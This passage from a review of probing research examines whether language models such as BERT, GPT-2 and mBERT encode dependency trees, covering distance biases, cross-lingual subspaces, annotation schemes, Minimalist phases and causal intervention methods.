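Averaged over relations, accuracy drops steeply over the first few words of distance and then levels off. For individual relations, Vigneaux and colleagues fit a straight line to accuracy as a function of the logarithm of the distance, so going from one word to two lowers the fitted accuracy as much as going from five to ten. The line fits well for negation and auxiliaries but badly for object clauses, as in "She said it rained". Object clauses span the widest range of distances, yet the probe's accuracy on them hardly changes with distance, so the bias towards nearby words differs between relations.

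The second factor they identify is the diversity of a relation's governors. Ordinary entropy measures how evenly the governors are spread over different words, but it treats "buy" and "purchase" as no more alike than "buy" and "green". Vigneaux and colleagues use a version that takes similarity into account:

H = −Σₓ p(x) log₂ Σᵧ Z(x, y) p(y)

Here p(x) is the share of the relation's edges whose governor is x, and Z(x, y) is the similarity of two words, from 0 for unrelated words to 1 for identical ones. If a relation has two unrelated governors, each governing half of its edges, H is 1 bit. If their similarity is 0.8 instead, the inner sum for each governor is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, and H falls to 0.15 bits.

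A regression then predicts each relation's score from the diversity of its governors, the average logarithm of its distances and the spread of those logarithms. For BERT-base, one more bit of diversity lowers the predicted score by 8 points. If the logarithms are natural, like those Vigneaux and colleagues use for the decay, doubling every distance lowers it by about 17 points (0.252 × ln 2). At the same average logarithm, more spread goes with a higher score. The table compares five ordinary models with a version of RoBERTa that other researchers had pretrained on sentences with shuffled words. The third column gives the share of the variation in scores between relations that the regression explains.

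| Model | Best UUAS | Explained | Effect of diversity | Effect of log distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 81.5% | 74% | −0.082 | −0.252 |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | 78.8% | 61% | −0.067 | −0.226 |
| ModernBERT-base | 76.2% | 70% | −0.056 | −0.216 |
| GPT-2-base | 77.6% | 74% | −0.076 | −0.218 |
| GPT-J-6B | 78.3% | 75% | −0.069 | −0.193 |
| RoBERTa, shuffled text | 9.3% | 20% | +0.014 | −0.002 |

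The pattern is nearly the same in all five ordinary models, which include left-to-right models and one with six billion parameters. Vigneaux and colleagues interpret the effect of diversity as a sign that the models' abstraction is limited, because a model with a fully abstract representation of "subject" would encode the relation equally well whatever the verb.

That explanation is plausible, but the probe could also be the limit, because it has to fit every relation with the same linear map. Relations with diverse governors may also be more ambiguous. A prepositional phrase can modify a verb or a noun, so it often has several candidate governors in a sentence, while an article usually has one. The regression doesn't include the number of candidates. It also covers only 42 relations in one English corpus, with a single trained probe for each point in a model.

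The model trained on shuffled text is meant to show that these patterns are not artefacts of the treebank or the method. But its UUAS of 9.3% is about what random scores achieve on this newspaper text, and random trees would show no decay with distance either. The score is also surprisingly low. ELMo's layer 0, which has no word order, gave 26.8% on the same treebank, and Chen and colleagues got 48.9% from vectors that contained only word positions. The shuffled model's input vectors contain both words and positions, yet its scores stayed between 8.4% and 9.3% from the input to the last layer. Something other than the missing word order, perhaps in the vectors or the probe's training, may have contributed to these low scores. Until someone explains them, the comparison is weak evidence about what word order adds.

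### Predicting hidden states from grammar

Words and grammar are hard to separate with an ordinary probe because they are correlated. If a probe predicts that "chef" is a noun, it may have used only the word's identity. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) instead train an encoding probe, a linear regression that predicts the numbers in a hidden state from known properties of the word and the sentence. They then remove a group of properties, retrain the regression and measure how much worse it predicts.

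The measure is the unexplained variance, which is 0 for a perfect prediction and 1 for a prediction no better than the average hidden state. Suppose it is 0.60 with all properties, 0.64 without the grammatical ones and 0.75 without the lexical ones. The grammatical properties then explain 0.04 that the lexical ones can't, and the lexical properties explain 0.15 that the grammatical ones can't. Variance that either group could explain alone counts toward neither figure.

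Shen and colleagues applied this to BERT-base and several speech models. The grammatical properties they used were part of speech, dependency label, depth in the tree, the depth of the whole tree, position in the sentence and sentence length. They represented the word itself with a fastText vector, which is the same for a word in every context. Removing either the grammatical properties or the word vectors made the prediction worse in every layer, and removing the word vectors had the larger effect. They conclude that BERT encodes syntactic information that the words alone don't explain.

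This supports the case that the hidden states contain more than word identity, but it is only indirect evidence about trees, because the properties don't include which word governs which. They do include position and sentence length, which aren't syntax and could account for some of the contribution. The word vectors have only 100 numbers, so part of speech may also help by supplying facts about a word that its vector lacks. A group's contribution also depends on how many features it has. In a speech model, cutting the word vectors to 25 numbers reduced their contribution to 57%, so words may rank above grammar partly because there are more lexical features.

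A more direct version for trees would predict the distance between two words' hidden states from the words, their positions and their linear distance, and then test whether adding the tree distance improves the prediction.

### Controls for a study of dependency trees

To show that hidden states encode dependency trees, without claiming that the model uses them, a study needs several controls. The first two matter most because even a high UUAS is hard to interpret without them.

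1. Run the same probe on the model's input vectors, which contain words and positions but no context, and on a copy of the model with random weights. The difference from the trained layers shows what context and training contribute.
2. Score a chain of neighbours and a majority tree on the same sentences, with the same treatment of punctuation. The majority tree is often the stronger baseline because it also includes common longer edges.
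3. If the probe is more complex than a linear map, train it on a control task or on random trees as well, and report both scores.
4. Choose the loss and the metric before comparing models, and use the same ones for all of them. A claim about edges calls for UUAS, and a claim about distances for DSpr.
5. Test the probe on nonsense sentences made of real words. Training another probe on such sentences would show whether a drop comes from the hidden states or from the change in material.
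6. Report accuracy by relation and by linear distance. Among pairs of words at the same linear distance, those joined by a gold edge should have smaller predicted distances than the others, which a preference for nearby words alone can't produce.
7. Repeat the training with different random seeds. In Arps and colleagues' tests, the standard deviation between seeds was at most 0.35 points, which is small beside the effect of nonce words but not beside the one-point differences that sometimes separate two models or layers.

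## What the recovered trees show about layers, languages and theories of grammar

Researchers also use tree probes to compare network layers, languages, annotation schemes and theories of grammar. An imperfect probe is good enough for this if its errors affect both sides of the comparison equally. Linear probes may not meet this condition, because they find short edges more easily than long ones, and edges near the root more easily than deep ones.

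### Where in the network phrases form

A UUAS for each layer shows where a probe recovers the most edges, but not whether some parts of the tree form before others. *Derivational Probing* (2025) divides the trees of simple sentences, such as "The concert caused a major stir", into a macro-structure and micro-structures. The macro-structure is the main verb with its direct dependents, here "concert" and "stir". The micro-structures are the phrases below the verb, here "the concert" and "a major stir". A network could build the phrases first and then link them to the verb (bottom-up), do the reverse (top-down), or build everything at once.

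To find out, the researchers train a separate structural probe for each layer ℓ. Its input is a weighted sum of all the layers up to ℓ:

mᵢ(ℓ) = γ Σₖ wₖ hᵢ(k), summed over k = 0, …, ℓ

where hᵢ(k) is the hidden state of word i at layer k. The weights wₖ add up to 1, and training sets both the weights and the scale γ. Because each mix includes all the earlier layers, a rise in the score at layer ℓ means that this layer added something. The score hardly falls in the highest layers, as it does when each layer has to stand alone.

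They then decode a full tree for each mix and compute S(ℓ), the share of gold edges found within one part of the tree. The expected layer is the average layer number, weighted by how much each layer improves the score:

E = Σ ℓ × [S(ℓ) − S(ℓ−1)] ÷ [S(L) − S(0)], summed over ℓ = 1, …, L

where L is the last layer. Here is a made-up example for a network with four layers:

| Part of the tree | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
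|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject phrase | 40% | 70% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Links to the main verb | 30% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 80% |

The subject phrase gains 30 points at layer 1 and 10 at layer 2, so its expected layer is (30 × 1 + 10 × 2) ÷ 40 = 1.25. The expected layer for the links to the main verb is (10 × 1 + 20 × 2 + 20 × 3) ÷ 50 = 2.2. Both parts end at 80%, but the phrase forms earlier.

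The researchers trained the probes on 40,000 automatically parsed, single-clause Wikipedia sentences. In both BERT-base and BERT-large, the links around the main verb had the highest expected layer in all four sentence patterns tested, which suggests that BERT builds trees from the bottom up.

Edge length could contribute to this result, because edges inside a phrase are often shorter than edges to the verb. But length can't be the whole explanation. In GPT-2 small and medium, phrase edges and verb edges had about the same expected layer, even though the edges were the same lengths as in BERT. Comparing phrase edges and verb edges of equal length within BERT would show how much length matters.

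The researchers also tested whether the timing matters for subject-verb agreement. They used 1,000 sentence pairs, such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes" and the same sentence with "avoids". BERT-base gave the grammatical version the higher probability in 984 pairs and BERT-large in 983. The links around the verb formed earlier in the failures than in the successes in BERT-base, but later in BERT-large. For example, the subject moved close to the verb around layer 5 in one BERT-large success and around layer 12 in one failure.

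*Derivational Probing* concludes that there may be an optimal range of layers for these links. The evidence is thin, because it rests on 16 failures in one model and 17 in the other, and the two models err in opposite directions. The illustrated cases also differ in more than timing, since both failures have two plural nouns before the verb, as in "The consultants behind the architects", while the second noun is singular in both successes. No experiment tested whether changing the timing changes agreement.

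### The parser state after each word

A left-to-right model has to work with unfinished sentences. "Even though the band left the party" can continue with "I stayed", which makes "the party" the object of "left", or with "went on", which makes it the subject of "went". *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models* (Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues, 2022) investigated which structure GPT-2 represents at each point.

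With the ordinary structural probe, GPT-2 XL reached a distance correlation (DSpr) of 0.85, the same as BERT-base, although it can't revise a word's vector when later words arrive. The probe's trees for the party sentence show how this is possible. Before the model reads "went", the minimum spanning tree links "party" to "left". The vector for "went" is closer to that of "party" than the vector for "left" is. Suppose the distances are 1.5 between "left" and "party", 1.0 between "party" and "went", and 1.2 between "left" and "went". The tree then uses the two shorter edges and drops the link between "left" and "party", although neither of their vectors has changed.

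A spanning tree is still a poor description of an unfinished sentence. It has to connect every word, even one whose governor hasn't appeared yet, and it gives a single answer where the model may be considering two. Eisape and colleagues therefore turned to transition-based parsing, which keeps unfinished pieces of the tree on a stack. At each step the parser generates the next word or links the top two pieces. "Left-arc" makes the top piece the governor, and "right-arc" makes it the dependent. For their example "the dog bit the vet", the steps are as follows, with each piece represented by its highest word:

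| Action | Stack afterwards | New edge |
|---|---|---|
| Generate "the" | the | |
| Generate "dog" | the, dog | |
| Left-arc | dog | dog → the |
| Generate "bit" | dog, bit | |
| Left-arc | bit | bit → dog |
| Generate "the" | bit, the | |
| Generate "vet" | bit, the, vet | |
| Left-arc | bit, vet | vet → the |
| Right-arc | bit | bit → vet |

A final right-arc attaches "bit" to the dummy root. The actions taken so far define the parser state, so a probe that predicts the actions from hidden states also recovers the state. Eisape and colleagues trained three such probes on the Penn Treebank:

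- The geometric probe uses the distance and depth of the structural probe. If the top two words are far apart, it favours generating another word. If they are close, it links them and makes the shallower one the governor.
- The MLP probe feeds the hidden states of the top two words into a small neural network, which chooses the action.
- The no-stack probe has no access to the stack. It predicts the next action from the previous actions and the hidden states of all the words so far.

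To parse a sentence, Eisape and colleagues kept the ten most probable analyses after each word. The MLP probe found more correct governors than the geometric one. The no-stack probe predicted individual actions best but found fewer correct governors than the MLP probe. They take these results as a sign that GPT-2's representation of syntax is stack-like, though not necessarily geometric.

The result is weaker evidence for a stack than it seems, because the parsing procedure maintains the stack and GPT-2 only supplies the vectors of the words on it. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) applies the same MLP design to pairs of words in Pythia-70m, a small open model, without the surrounding parser. The probe shows that the hidden states of two words indicate whether and how to link them, but because the probe is a non-linear network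 trained on a treebank, it may have learned some of this itself.

The connection to GPT-2's predictions is more informative. If the verb is "performed" instead of "left", "the party" can't be its object. GPT-2 gave "went on" a higher probability after "performed", and the MLP probe's estimates for the link between the verb and "party" shifted accordingly.

Eisape and colleagues also edited the hidden states in small steps, each raising the probability that the probe gave to one of the two analyses. With the MLP probe, continuations matching that analysis became more likely in several layers of both GPT-2 models. The paper reports the largest increase, at layer 2 of the small model, as both about eightfold and 3 nats, which is about twentyfold. Edits with the other two probes didn't have the expected effect. They describe even the successful effects as small in absolute terms.

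### A subspace shared across languages

Multilingual BERT (mBERT) learned from text in 104 languages, and it could have stored the grammar of each one separately. Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020) used the structural probe to test whether it did in *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*. The rows of the probe's matrix B define a subspace, the part of the hidden state that the probe uses. If a B trained on some languages also recovers trees in another, mBERT must encode syntax similarly in all of them.

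The study used Universal Dependencies trees for eleven languages. The table gives UUAS for five of them and the average for all eleven. The baseline is the higher of two scores, one from a chain that links each word to the next and one from an mBERT whose attention layers have random weights.

| Test language | Baseline | Probe trained on the same language | On the ten others | On all eleven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
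| Arabic | 57.1% | 72.8% | 70.4% | 72.0% |
| Chinese | 44.2% | 66.3% | 51.3% | 57.8% |
| English | 57.4% | 80.1% | 68.9% | 75.9% |
| Latvian | 53.0% | 77.1% | 73.7% | 75.1% |
| Spanish | 55.3% | 79.4% | 75.5% | 77.6% |
| Average of eleven | 54.9% | 76.8% | 70.4% | 74.1% |

On average, a probe that had never seen the test language kept about 70% of the gain over the baseline. Spanish and Latvian lost only three or four points, but Chinese lost fifteen, leaving it seven points above the baseline. The subspaces therefore overlap substantially but are not identical. Training on the single best other language gave an average of 68.5%, although Chi and colleagues chose that language after seeing the results.

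They also measured the angles between the subspaces of different languages. For each test language, they ranked the other languages twice, once by how well their probes transferred to it and once by how small the angle was. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.78, so probes tend to transfer better between languages whose subspaces are close.

Another experiment tested whether the shared subspace depends on word order. French places some adjectives before the noun and others after it. Probes trained on languages in which nearly all adjectives come first, such as German and English, found 84.3% of the French edges to adjectives before the noun and 86.2% of those to adjectives after it. This suggests that the subspace covers both orders, although a preference for nearby words would also help with both, since adjectives are usually close to their nouns in either order.

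B also brought out distinctions between types of dependency, although the probe was trained without labels. Chi and colleagues subtracted the mapped vector of each dependent from that of its governor and plotted the differences in two dimensions. The differences formed clusters that largely matched the labels of Universal Dependencies and contained edges from several languages. Some clusters differed from those labels. Adjectives before the noun were separate from those after it, and definite articles at the start of a sentence were separate from other definite articles. The plots were made with t-SNE, which can exaggerate clusters, and a simpler projection of the same differences showed no clear pattern.

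Shared vocabulary may explain part of the transfer, because related languages share many subwords. Chi and colleagues couldn't separate this effect from a deeper similarity for every pair of languages, but they note that transfer also occurs between languages that share very few subwords.

### Two annotation schemes

Chi and colleagues used Universal Dependencies (UD) trees, in which content words govern function words. Kulmizev and colleagues asked whether language models fit Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD) better. SUD is a variant of UD in which function words often govern content words instead. In "has chased the cat from the room", UD makes "chased" govern both "has" and "room", and attaches "from" to "room". In SUD, "has" governs "chased", "chased" governs "from", and "from" governs "room".

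They trained distance and depth probes on the UD and SUD versions of treebanks in 13 languages, using mBERT and a separate ELMo for each language. With mBERT, the average UAS was 3 points higher for UD at layer 7 and 4 points higher for a weighted average of all layers. The advantage exceeded 10 points in Italian and Japanese. UAS tended to be higher for SUD in Basque, Turkish and, to a lesser extent, Finnish, mostly in the lowest and highest layers. Cutting all the treebanks to the size of the smallest hardly changed the differences.

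Tree shape seems to explain most of UD's advantage over SUD. SUD places function words between content words, which makes its trees taller. The average height, counted in edges from the root to the deepest word, is 5.91 in SUD and 4.20 in UD. Japanese has many function words, and its average height rises from 4.40 in UD to 8.18 in SUD. In Turkish, which uses word endings instead of many of these function words, it rises only from 3.01 to 3.37. Across the 13 languages, the increase in height correlated with the UD advantage at 0.82. Edge length can't explain the advantage, because UD edges are slightly longer on average.

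The preference may therefore come from the probe, which does worse in deep trees, rather than from the language models. Kulmizev and colleagues also trained full parsers on both schemes, and the parsers found almost the same share of governors, 89.9% for UD and 89.6% for SUD. If mBERT lacked the information needed for SUD trees, one might expect a gap here too, although training the parsers also changed mBERT. The scheme a model appears to prefer depends partly on how it is measured, since the attention heads that Sashida and colleagues examined link verbs to prepositions, as SUD does, more reliably than to nouns.

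### Testing theories beyond dependency grammar

Generative grammar, the tradition founded by Noam Chomsky, assumes much more structure than a dependency tree contains. In its current form, Minimalism, sentences consist of nested phrases with unpronounced elements, and words can move from one position to another. In "What did she think he ate?", "what" starts out as the object of "ate" and moves to the front.

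A distance probe trained only on dependency trees can test a theory of grammar that posits more structure than those trees do. Researchers choose sentences in which two words are always the same number of edges apart in the dependency tree, but the richer theory puts different amounts of structure between them. If the probe's distances differ, something other than its training target must be responsible. The cause could be the structure the theory describes, but it could also be the choice of words, sentence length or an error in the assumed dependency tree.

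Kennedy (2025), in *Evidence of Hierarchically-Complex Syntactic Structure Within BERT’s Word Representations*, used questions with three kinds of embedded clause:

- The bare clause has an untensed verb without "to": "What did she see him eat?"
- The infinitival clause adds "to": "What did she expect him to eat?"
- The finite clause has a tensed verb: "What did she think he ate?"

"What" is one edge from the last verb in all three dependency trees. In her Minimalist trees, the distance is about 11 steps for the bare clause, 13 for the infinitival one and 15 for the finite one. She applied the published probe for layer 16 of BERT-large to 18,252 questions, some with two embedded clauses, and analysed only the 4,034 in which the spanning tree linked "what" to the correct verb. This selection is a problem because whether the tree contains that link depends on the predicted distance, which is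 the quantity under study.

The distances were clearly longer for finite clauses than for bare ones. By the published regression coefficients, the difference was about 0.09 with four words between "what" and the verb, and 0.26 with ten. The infinitival clauses fit the theory less well. By the same coefficients, their distances were longer than those of bare clauses only when more than seven words intervened, and shorter otherwise. Kennedy considers whether BERT only distinguishes finite clauses from the rest, but argues that the difference between infinitival and bare clauses counts against this.

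*Evidence of Generative Syntax in LLMs* (2025) reports a similar result for verbs like "seem" and verbs like "try". "She seemed to leave" and "She tried to leave" have the same dependency tree, but in the paper's analysis "try" takes a larger clause than "seem". The predicted distances between words in the main clause and words in the embedded clause were longer for verbs like "try". The two groups of verbs also differ in meaning, so word choice could explain the difference.

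### Phases in 13 models

In *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, Chen and Chin (2026) extended the design to 13 models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They tested phases, the units that sentences are built from in recent versions of Minimalism. Once a phase is complete, most of its contents are closed to further operations. In the analysis they adopt, a finite clause adds two phases to the path of "what", an infinitival clause adds one and a bare clause adds none.

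They generated 1,000 sets of three questions like Kennedy's and measured two distances with probes trained on an English UD treebank. The results, compared with the bare clause, were:

| Embedded clause | Phase boundaries crossed by "what" | "What" to embedded subject | Embedded subject to its verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinitival | 2 | longer in 10 of 13 models | longer in all 13 |
| Finite | 3 | longer in all 13 | shorter in all 13 |

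The opposite signs in the last column are the main finding. The differences are modest, with medians between 0.08 and 0.31 against a typical baseline of 2 to 3, but they appear at a majority of layers in every model. Chen and Chin offer what they call one possible account, which assumes that words within a completed phase are represented closer together. In both kinds of clause, a phase boundary separates the subject from its verb, which increases the distance between them. In a finite clause, a larger phase also contains them both, which reduces the distance. Phase theory doesn't predict which effect is stronger, so it could also have accommodated a longer distance.

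Sentence length explains half of the pattern. In "him to eat", the word "to" separates the subject from the verb, which would lengthen the distance between them even if there were no phases. But length can't explain why the subject and verb are closer in "he ate" than in "him eat", since they are adjacent in both.

The dependency trees may explain that half. In Kennedy's trees for these questions, "him" is the object of "see" or "expect", which puts it two edges from "eat", while "he" is one edge from "ate". Chen and Chin treat the pronoun as the subject of the lower verb throughout, and their automatic parser gave a constant distance in 98.8% of the sets. But if the treebank that trained the probes follows Kennedy's analysis, a probe that had learned only dependency distances would also place "he" closer to "ate" than "him" is to "eat". Chen and Chin mention this analysis and reply that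 the distance only has to be constant across the three clauses, but under this analysis it varies.

The distance from "what" to the subject is harder to explain this way. On Kennedy's analysis it would be three edges for "him" and two for "he", so the finite clause should have the shorter distance, but all 13 models show the opposite. Word choice is a more likely explanation. The models process text from left to right and "what" comes first, so its vector is the same in all three questions. When a model reaches the subject, the questions differ only in the main verb and, for pronouns, in the choice between "him" and "he". The whole effect must come from these words and what the model predicts will follow them. Separately analysing the subjects that have only one form, such as "the student", would show how much the pronouns contribute.

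To control for the verb's meaning, Chen and Chin used "expect" in both kinds of clause, comparing "What did she expect he ate?" with "What did she expect him to eat?" The distance from the subject to its verb was again longer in the infinitival clause in all 13 models, by 0.19 to 0.39, so the order doesn't depend on using different verbs. However, the infinitival clauses still differ from the finite ones in containing "to". The opposite signs are also less stable than the order, since the finite distance was now slightly longer than the distance in bare clauses in four models.

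Their strongest experiment uses activation patching, which replaces part of a model's internal state with the state from another sentence. While a model processed "What did she expect him to eat?", they replaced the vector of "expect" in an early layer with that of a verb like "think" from a matching question. If the models represent phases, this should lengthen the distance from "what" to the subject and shorten the distance from the subject to its verb. The reverse replacement should do the opposite. In 8 of the 13 models, all four changes were in the predicted direction, and in 11, at least one of the two replacements changed both distances as predicted. Replacing a verb's vector with that of another verb that takes the same kind of clause had smaller effects with no consistent direction.

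Since the words of the question stay the same, its length and the presence of "to" can't explain these changes. The patch doesn't rule out an effect of word choice, because it changes the model's representation of the main verb. "Think" usually precedes a clause with its own tensed verb, and "expect" often precedes an infinitive. A model that had learned these patterns might shift both distances without representing phases. The experiment is good evidence that the kind of clause a verb takes affects how most of these models represent the words that follow. Universal Dependencies already records much of that difference in its labels for embedded clauses, but a distance probe doesn't use those labels.

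## Whether models use the syntax that probes find

A probe can decode a tree from the hidden states with a high UUAS even if the model's output doesn't depend on that tree.

Researchers have tested in two ways whether models use the syntax that probes find. Some edit a model's hidden states and check whether its predictions change accordingly, as Chen and Chin did when they swapped the vectors of main verbs. Others compare many models to see whether those with higher probe scores also handle grammar better.

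### Editing a hidden state towards another parse

*What if This Modified That?* (Tucker, Qian and Levy, 2021) explains its method with the sentence "I shot the elephant wearing my pajamas" and the question "Who wore the pajamas?" If "wearing" depends on "elephant", the answer is the elephant. If it depends on "shot", which is how treebanks usually annotate the other reading, the answer is the speaker. In the second tree, "wearing", "my" and "pajamas" are one edge closer to "I" and "shot" than in the first, and one edge further from "the" and "elephant". Twelve of the 21 distances between pairs of words in the tree therefore change, although the words stay the same.

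The method has five steps:

1. Train a tree probe on the hidden states of one layer, using ordinary treebank sentences, and then freeze it.
2. Run the ambiguous sentence through the model up to that layer and store the hidden states, z.
3. Write down the parse that the edited states should encode, p.
4. Change the hidden states by gradient descent until the probe's output matches p as closely as possible.
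5. Feed the edited states, z′, into the next layer, let the model finish, and compare its prediction with the original one.

In the fourth step, z′ starts out equal to z, and each update moves it a little in the direction that reduces the probe's loss L:

z′ ← z′ − η ∇L(f(z′), p)

Here f is the probe, η is the step size and the gradient is taken with respect to z′. Training a probe works the same way, except that it updates the probe instead of the hidden states. Tucker and colleagues stop after 5,000 consecutive updates without improvement.

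If the answer changes from "the elephant" to "I", the later layers depend on something the probe also detects. If the probe's tree changes but the answer doesn't, the probe may have been detecting something the model doesn't use.

The pajamas sentence is only an illustration. The experiments used four sets of generated sentences, two for a BERT that fills in masked words and two for a BERT trained further to answer questions. Both models have 24 layers.

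| Task | Example | What the parse decides | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked word | The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling. | "was" or "were" | 243 |
| Masked word | When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran. | an adverb such as "immediately" or a word such as "she" | 60 |
| Question | The smart women and rich men who were desperate bribed the judge. Who was desperate? | both groups or only the men | 192 |
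| Question | The girl saw the boy with the telescope. Who had the telescope? | the girl or the boy | 144 |

For each layer, Tucker and colleagues trained Hewitt and Manning's linear depth and distance probes, as well as two distance probes that were small neural networks, one with two layers and one with three.

In the masked-word model, the distance probes had the expected effect, and the three-layer probe worked best. In the first set of sentences, editing towards the plural parse made plural verbs more likely than editing towards the singular parse did, at every layer from 4 to 21. In the second set, adverbs responded in the same way at layers 5 to 19. The depth probe had no consistent effect in either set. Tucker and colleagues conclude that BERT uses a representation of syntax that resembles tree distance. Their measure covers only a short list of candidate words, five in the first set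 and 18 in the second, so it can't detect whether an edit made some unrelated word more likely.

In the question-answering model, the choice of layer affected the answers more than the choice of parse did, although the probe's trees changed as intended. The model may have stopped using syntax during its further training, but Tucker and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove this.

If the three-layer probe had only learned to parse from the treebank, editing the representations it takes as input would hardly have moved BERT's predictions in the right direction. Interventions therefore offer some protection against overinterpreting a complex probe.

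### Redundant copies and dropout probes

Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022) point out in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* that a negative result can occur because the hidden state encodes the parse redundantly. Suppose that two entries of a hidden state, a and b, both encode the parse of the pajamas sentence, with −1 for the elephant and +1 for the speaker. A linear probe computes w₁a + w₂b. Since a and b are always equal, any weights that add up to 1 work equally well, and training might end with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. The gradient with respect to b is then zero, so the edit changes a but not b. If the later layers use only b, the answer stays the same even though the model uses the parse.

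A hidden state may store the same syntactic information twice, and a probe may then read only one copy. Dropout prevents this by hiding a random part of the hidden state from the probe in each round of training. If the probe is trained with squared error and gives the two copies weights w₁ and w₂, the random masking adds a penalty proportional to w₁² + w₂². For a given sum of the weights, this penalty is smallest when they are equal, so the probe uses both copies, and editing the hidden state through it changes both.

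Tucker and colleagues tested whether BERT stores syntax redundantly by estimating how much information a hidden state contains about a word's depth in the tree. For the masked-word model, they estimated 2.2 nats in the first half of the vector, 2.6 in the second half and 2.7 in the whole vector. If the halves held separate information, the whole would contain at least 4.8 nats. The absolute figures look too high, because 2.7 nats would require about fifteen equally common depths. But the comparison suggests that either half is nearly as informative as the whole.

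They then repeated the editing experiments on four versions of BERT-base. In the masked-word model, edits made using a depth probe trained with dropout also shifted the predictions, so the earlier failure of depth probes was not good evidence that BERT ignores depth.

Adding dropout to the probe also changed the finding for question answering. When Tucker and colleagues edited layer 2 through an ordinary distance probe, the choice of parse shifted the answer by at most 2% on 256 questions like "I saw the men and the women were tall. Who was tall?" With a dropout rate of 0.5, the shift was roughly 20%. The effects were smaller for relative clauses and for sentences like the one about the telescope.

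Dropout explains only part of the difference from the 2021 results. The question-answering model was also smaller, and the probes trained for up to 100 passes through the data instead of 30. With longer training, even the distance probe without dropout had a small effect. Dropout also made the probes slightly worse at recovering trees, so the probe with the best score isn't necessarily the one that best matches what the model uses.

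Tucker and colleagues also improved the question-answering model's answers by editing layer 4 towards the correct parse. They did this on 288 questions such as "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which was green. What was green?", where the singular verb "was" shows that the answer is the cabinet. The gain from dropout was modest. On the small validation set they used to choose the layer, the best layer-4 F1 score, which measures the overlap between the given and correct answers, was 75.8 with dropout and 73.4 without.

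No edit shifted the probabilities of two other models by more than 1%. Both had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One of them scored 50% on pairs like "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced", because it always judged that the second sentence follows. Supplying the correct parse didn't help, which suggests that its judgements don't depend on the parse. The other model had trained on sentences of this kind and scored 99%, so a correct parse could hardly improve it. But it also gave the same answer to a set of ambiguous sentences whichever parse the edit favoured.

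Dropout probes reduce the risk of missing a causal role for syntax, but they may increase the risk of finding one where none exists. A probe that uses everything correlated with the parse also picks up features that merely accompany it, and the edit changes those features too.

### Relative clauses and verb agreement

Editing towards another tree changes many distances at once. In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021), Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues changed only one feature, whether a word is inside a relative clause. In "The skater the officers love ___ happy", the missing verb is outside the clause and should be "is", to agree with "skater". If BERT represented the verb as inside the clause, it should be more likely to choose "are", to agree with "officers".

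Their method, AlterRep, begins with a linear classifier that separates words inside relative clauses from words outside them. They remove the direction that the classifier uses, train another classifier on what remains, and repeat this until they have eight perpendicular directions. The hidden state h of a word is then the sum of its components along these directions and a remainder:

h = h_rest + Σ h_w, summed over the eight directions w

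To encode "inside", AlterRep flips every component that points to "outside" and multiplies all eight by four. If negative values mean "outside", a component of −0.5 becomes +2. To encode "outside" more strongly, AlterRep changes the same component to −2. The rest of the representation doesn't change. Ravfogel and colleagues trained the classifiers on past-tense sentences to keep agreement out of the eight directions, since English verbs rarely show number in the past tense.

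They edited the vector of the masked verb in one layer at a time and measured how BERT divided its probability between "is" and "are". Before any edit, BERT-base gave the wrong verb 8% of this probability in sentences whose two nouns differed in number. Encoding "inside" raised this share by up to 14 percentage points, at layer 7. Encoding "outside" lowered it by at most 2 points, which is within the margin of error, but the initial 8% left little room for improvement. In the sentences where BERT preferred the wrong verb before the edit, encoding "outside" lowered the wrong verb's share by up to 16 points.

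The edits had the predicted effect only in layers 5 to 8, although the classifiers could detect relative clauses in all twelve layers. In BERT-large, the edits worked only in layers 12 to 17 of 24. A layer chosen for its probe accuracy may therefore contain the information without using it for the prediction.

Directions learned from one type of relative clause, such as "that the employee welcomed", also affected agreement in sentences with other types, such as "that welcomed the employee", though less strongly. BERT-base therefore seems to represent relative clauses partly as a single category. This is evidence that it uses a syntactic feature, but not that it uses a complete dependency tree.

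### What else an edit may change

Gradient descent reduces the probe's loss, but the procedure does not keep the edited vector close to those that the model produces from real sentences. AlterRep has the same weakness because it makes eight components four times as large. Later layers may respond unpredictably to such vectors. In *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax*, Amini, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) similarly object that researchers who edit a hidden state often cannot make sure that only the intended property changes.

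Tucker and colleagues compare their edits to adversarial attacks, which make tiny changes to an image so that a network misclassifies it. They argue that an attack pushes the network towards a wrong answer, while their edits move between two valid readings of the same sentence. This makes nonsense less likely but doesn't guarantee that the edited vector resembles those the model normally computes. The comparison between the two parses is more reassuring, since general damage from editing would not by itself favour plural verbs after one edit and singular verbs after the other. In the experiment that supplied correct parses, however, the strongest edits through probes with the highest dropout rates made the answers worse. In their 2022 paper, they suspect that these edits produced vectors unlike any the model normally computes.

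Ravfogel and colleagues ran two controls. First, they applied the same edit along eight random directions, which changed BERT-base's error only slightly and not in the predicted pattern. Second, they applied the original edit to sentences where it shouldn't matter, because both nouns had the same number or there was no relative clause, and the error didn't change significantly. These controls rule out a general effect of large edits, at least in the bigger models; random directions had more influence in the smaller versions of BERT. The controls can't rule out that the original eight directions encode some other property that correlates with relative clauses.

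Amini and colleagues avoid the problem by editing the sentence instead of the vector. For example, they change the Spanish "El programador talentoso" to "La programadora talentosa", which makes the programmer a woman. They use a dependency tree to find the other words that must change with the noun. The model computes all the hidden states itself, so none are artificial. Adding such sentences to the data also exposed a weakness of ordinary probes, whose accuracy in predicting gender from a whole sentence's representation fell from over 90% to around 60%. But this method can't replace the edits in the pajamas example, because changing the words can't separate two readings of the same sentence. Activation patching, which Chen and Chin use, is a compromise. It inserts vectors that the model computed for another sentence, but it may still change more than the syntax.

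### Probe scores and grammatical judgements in 32 models

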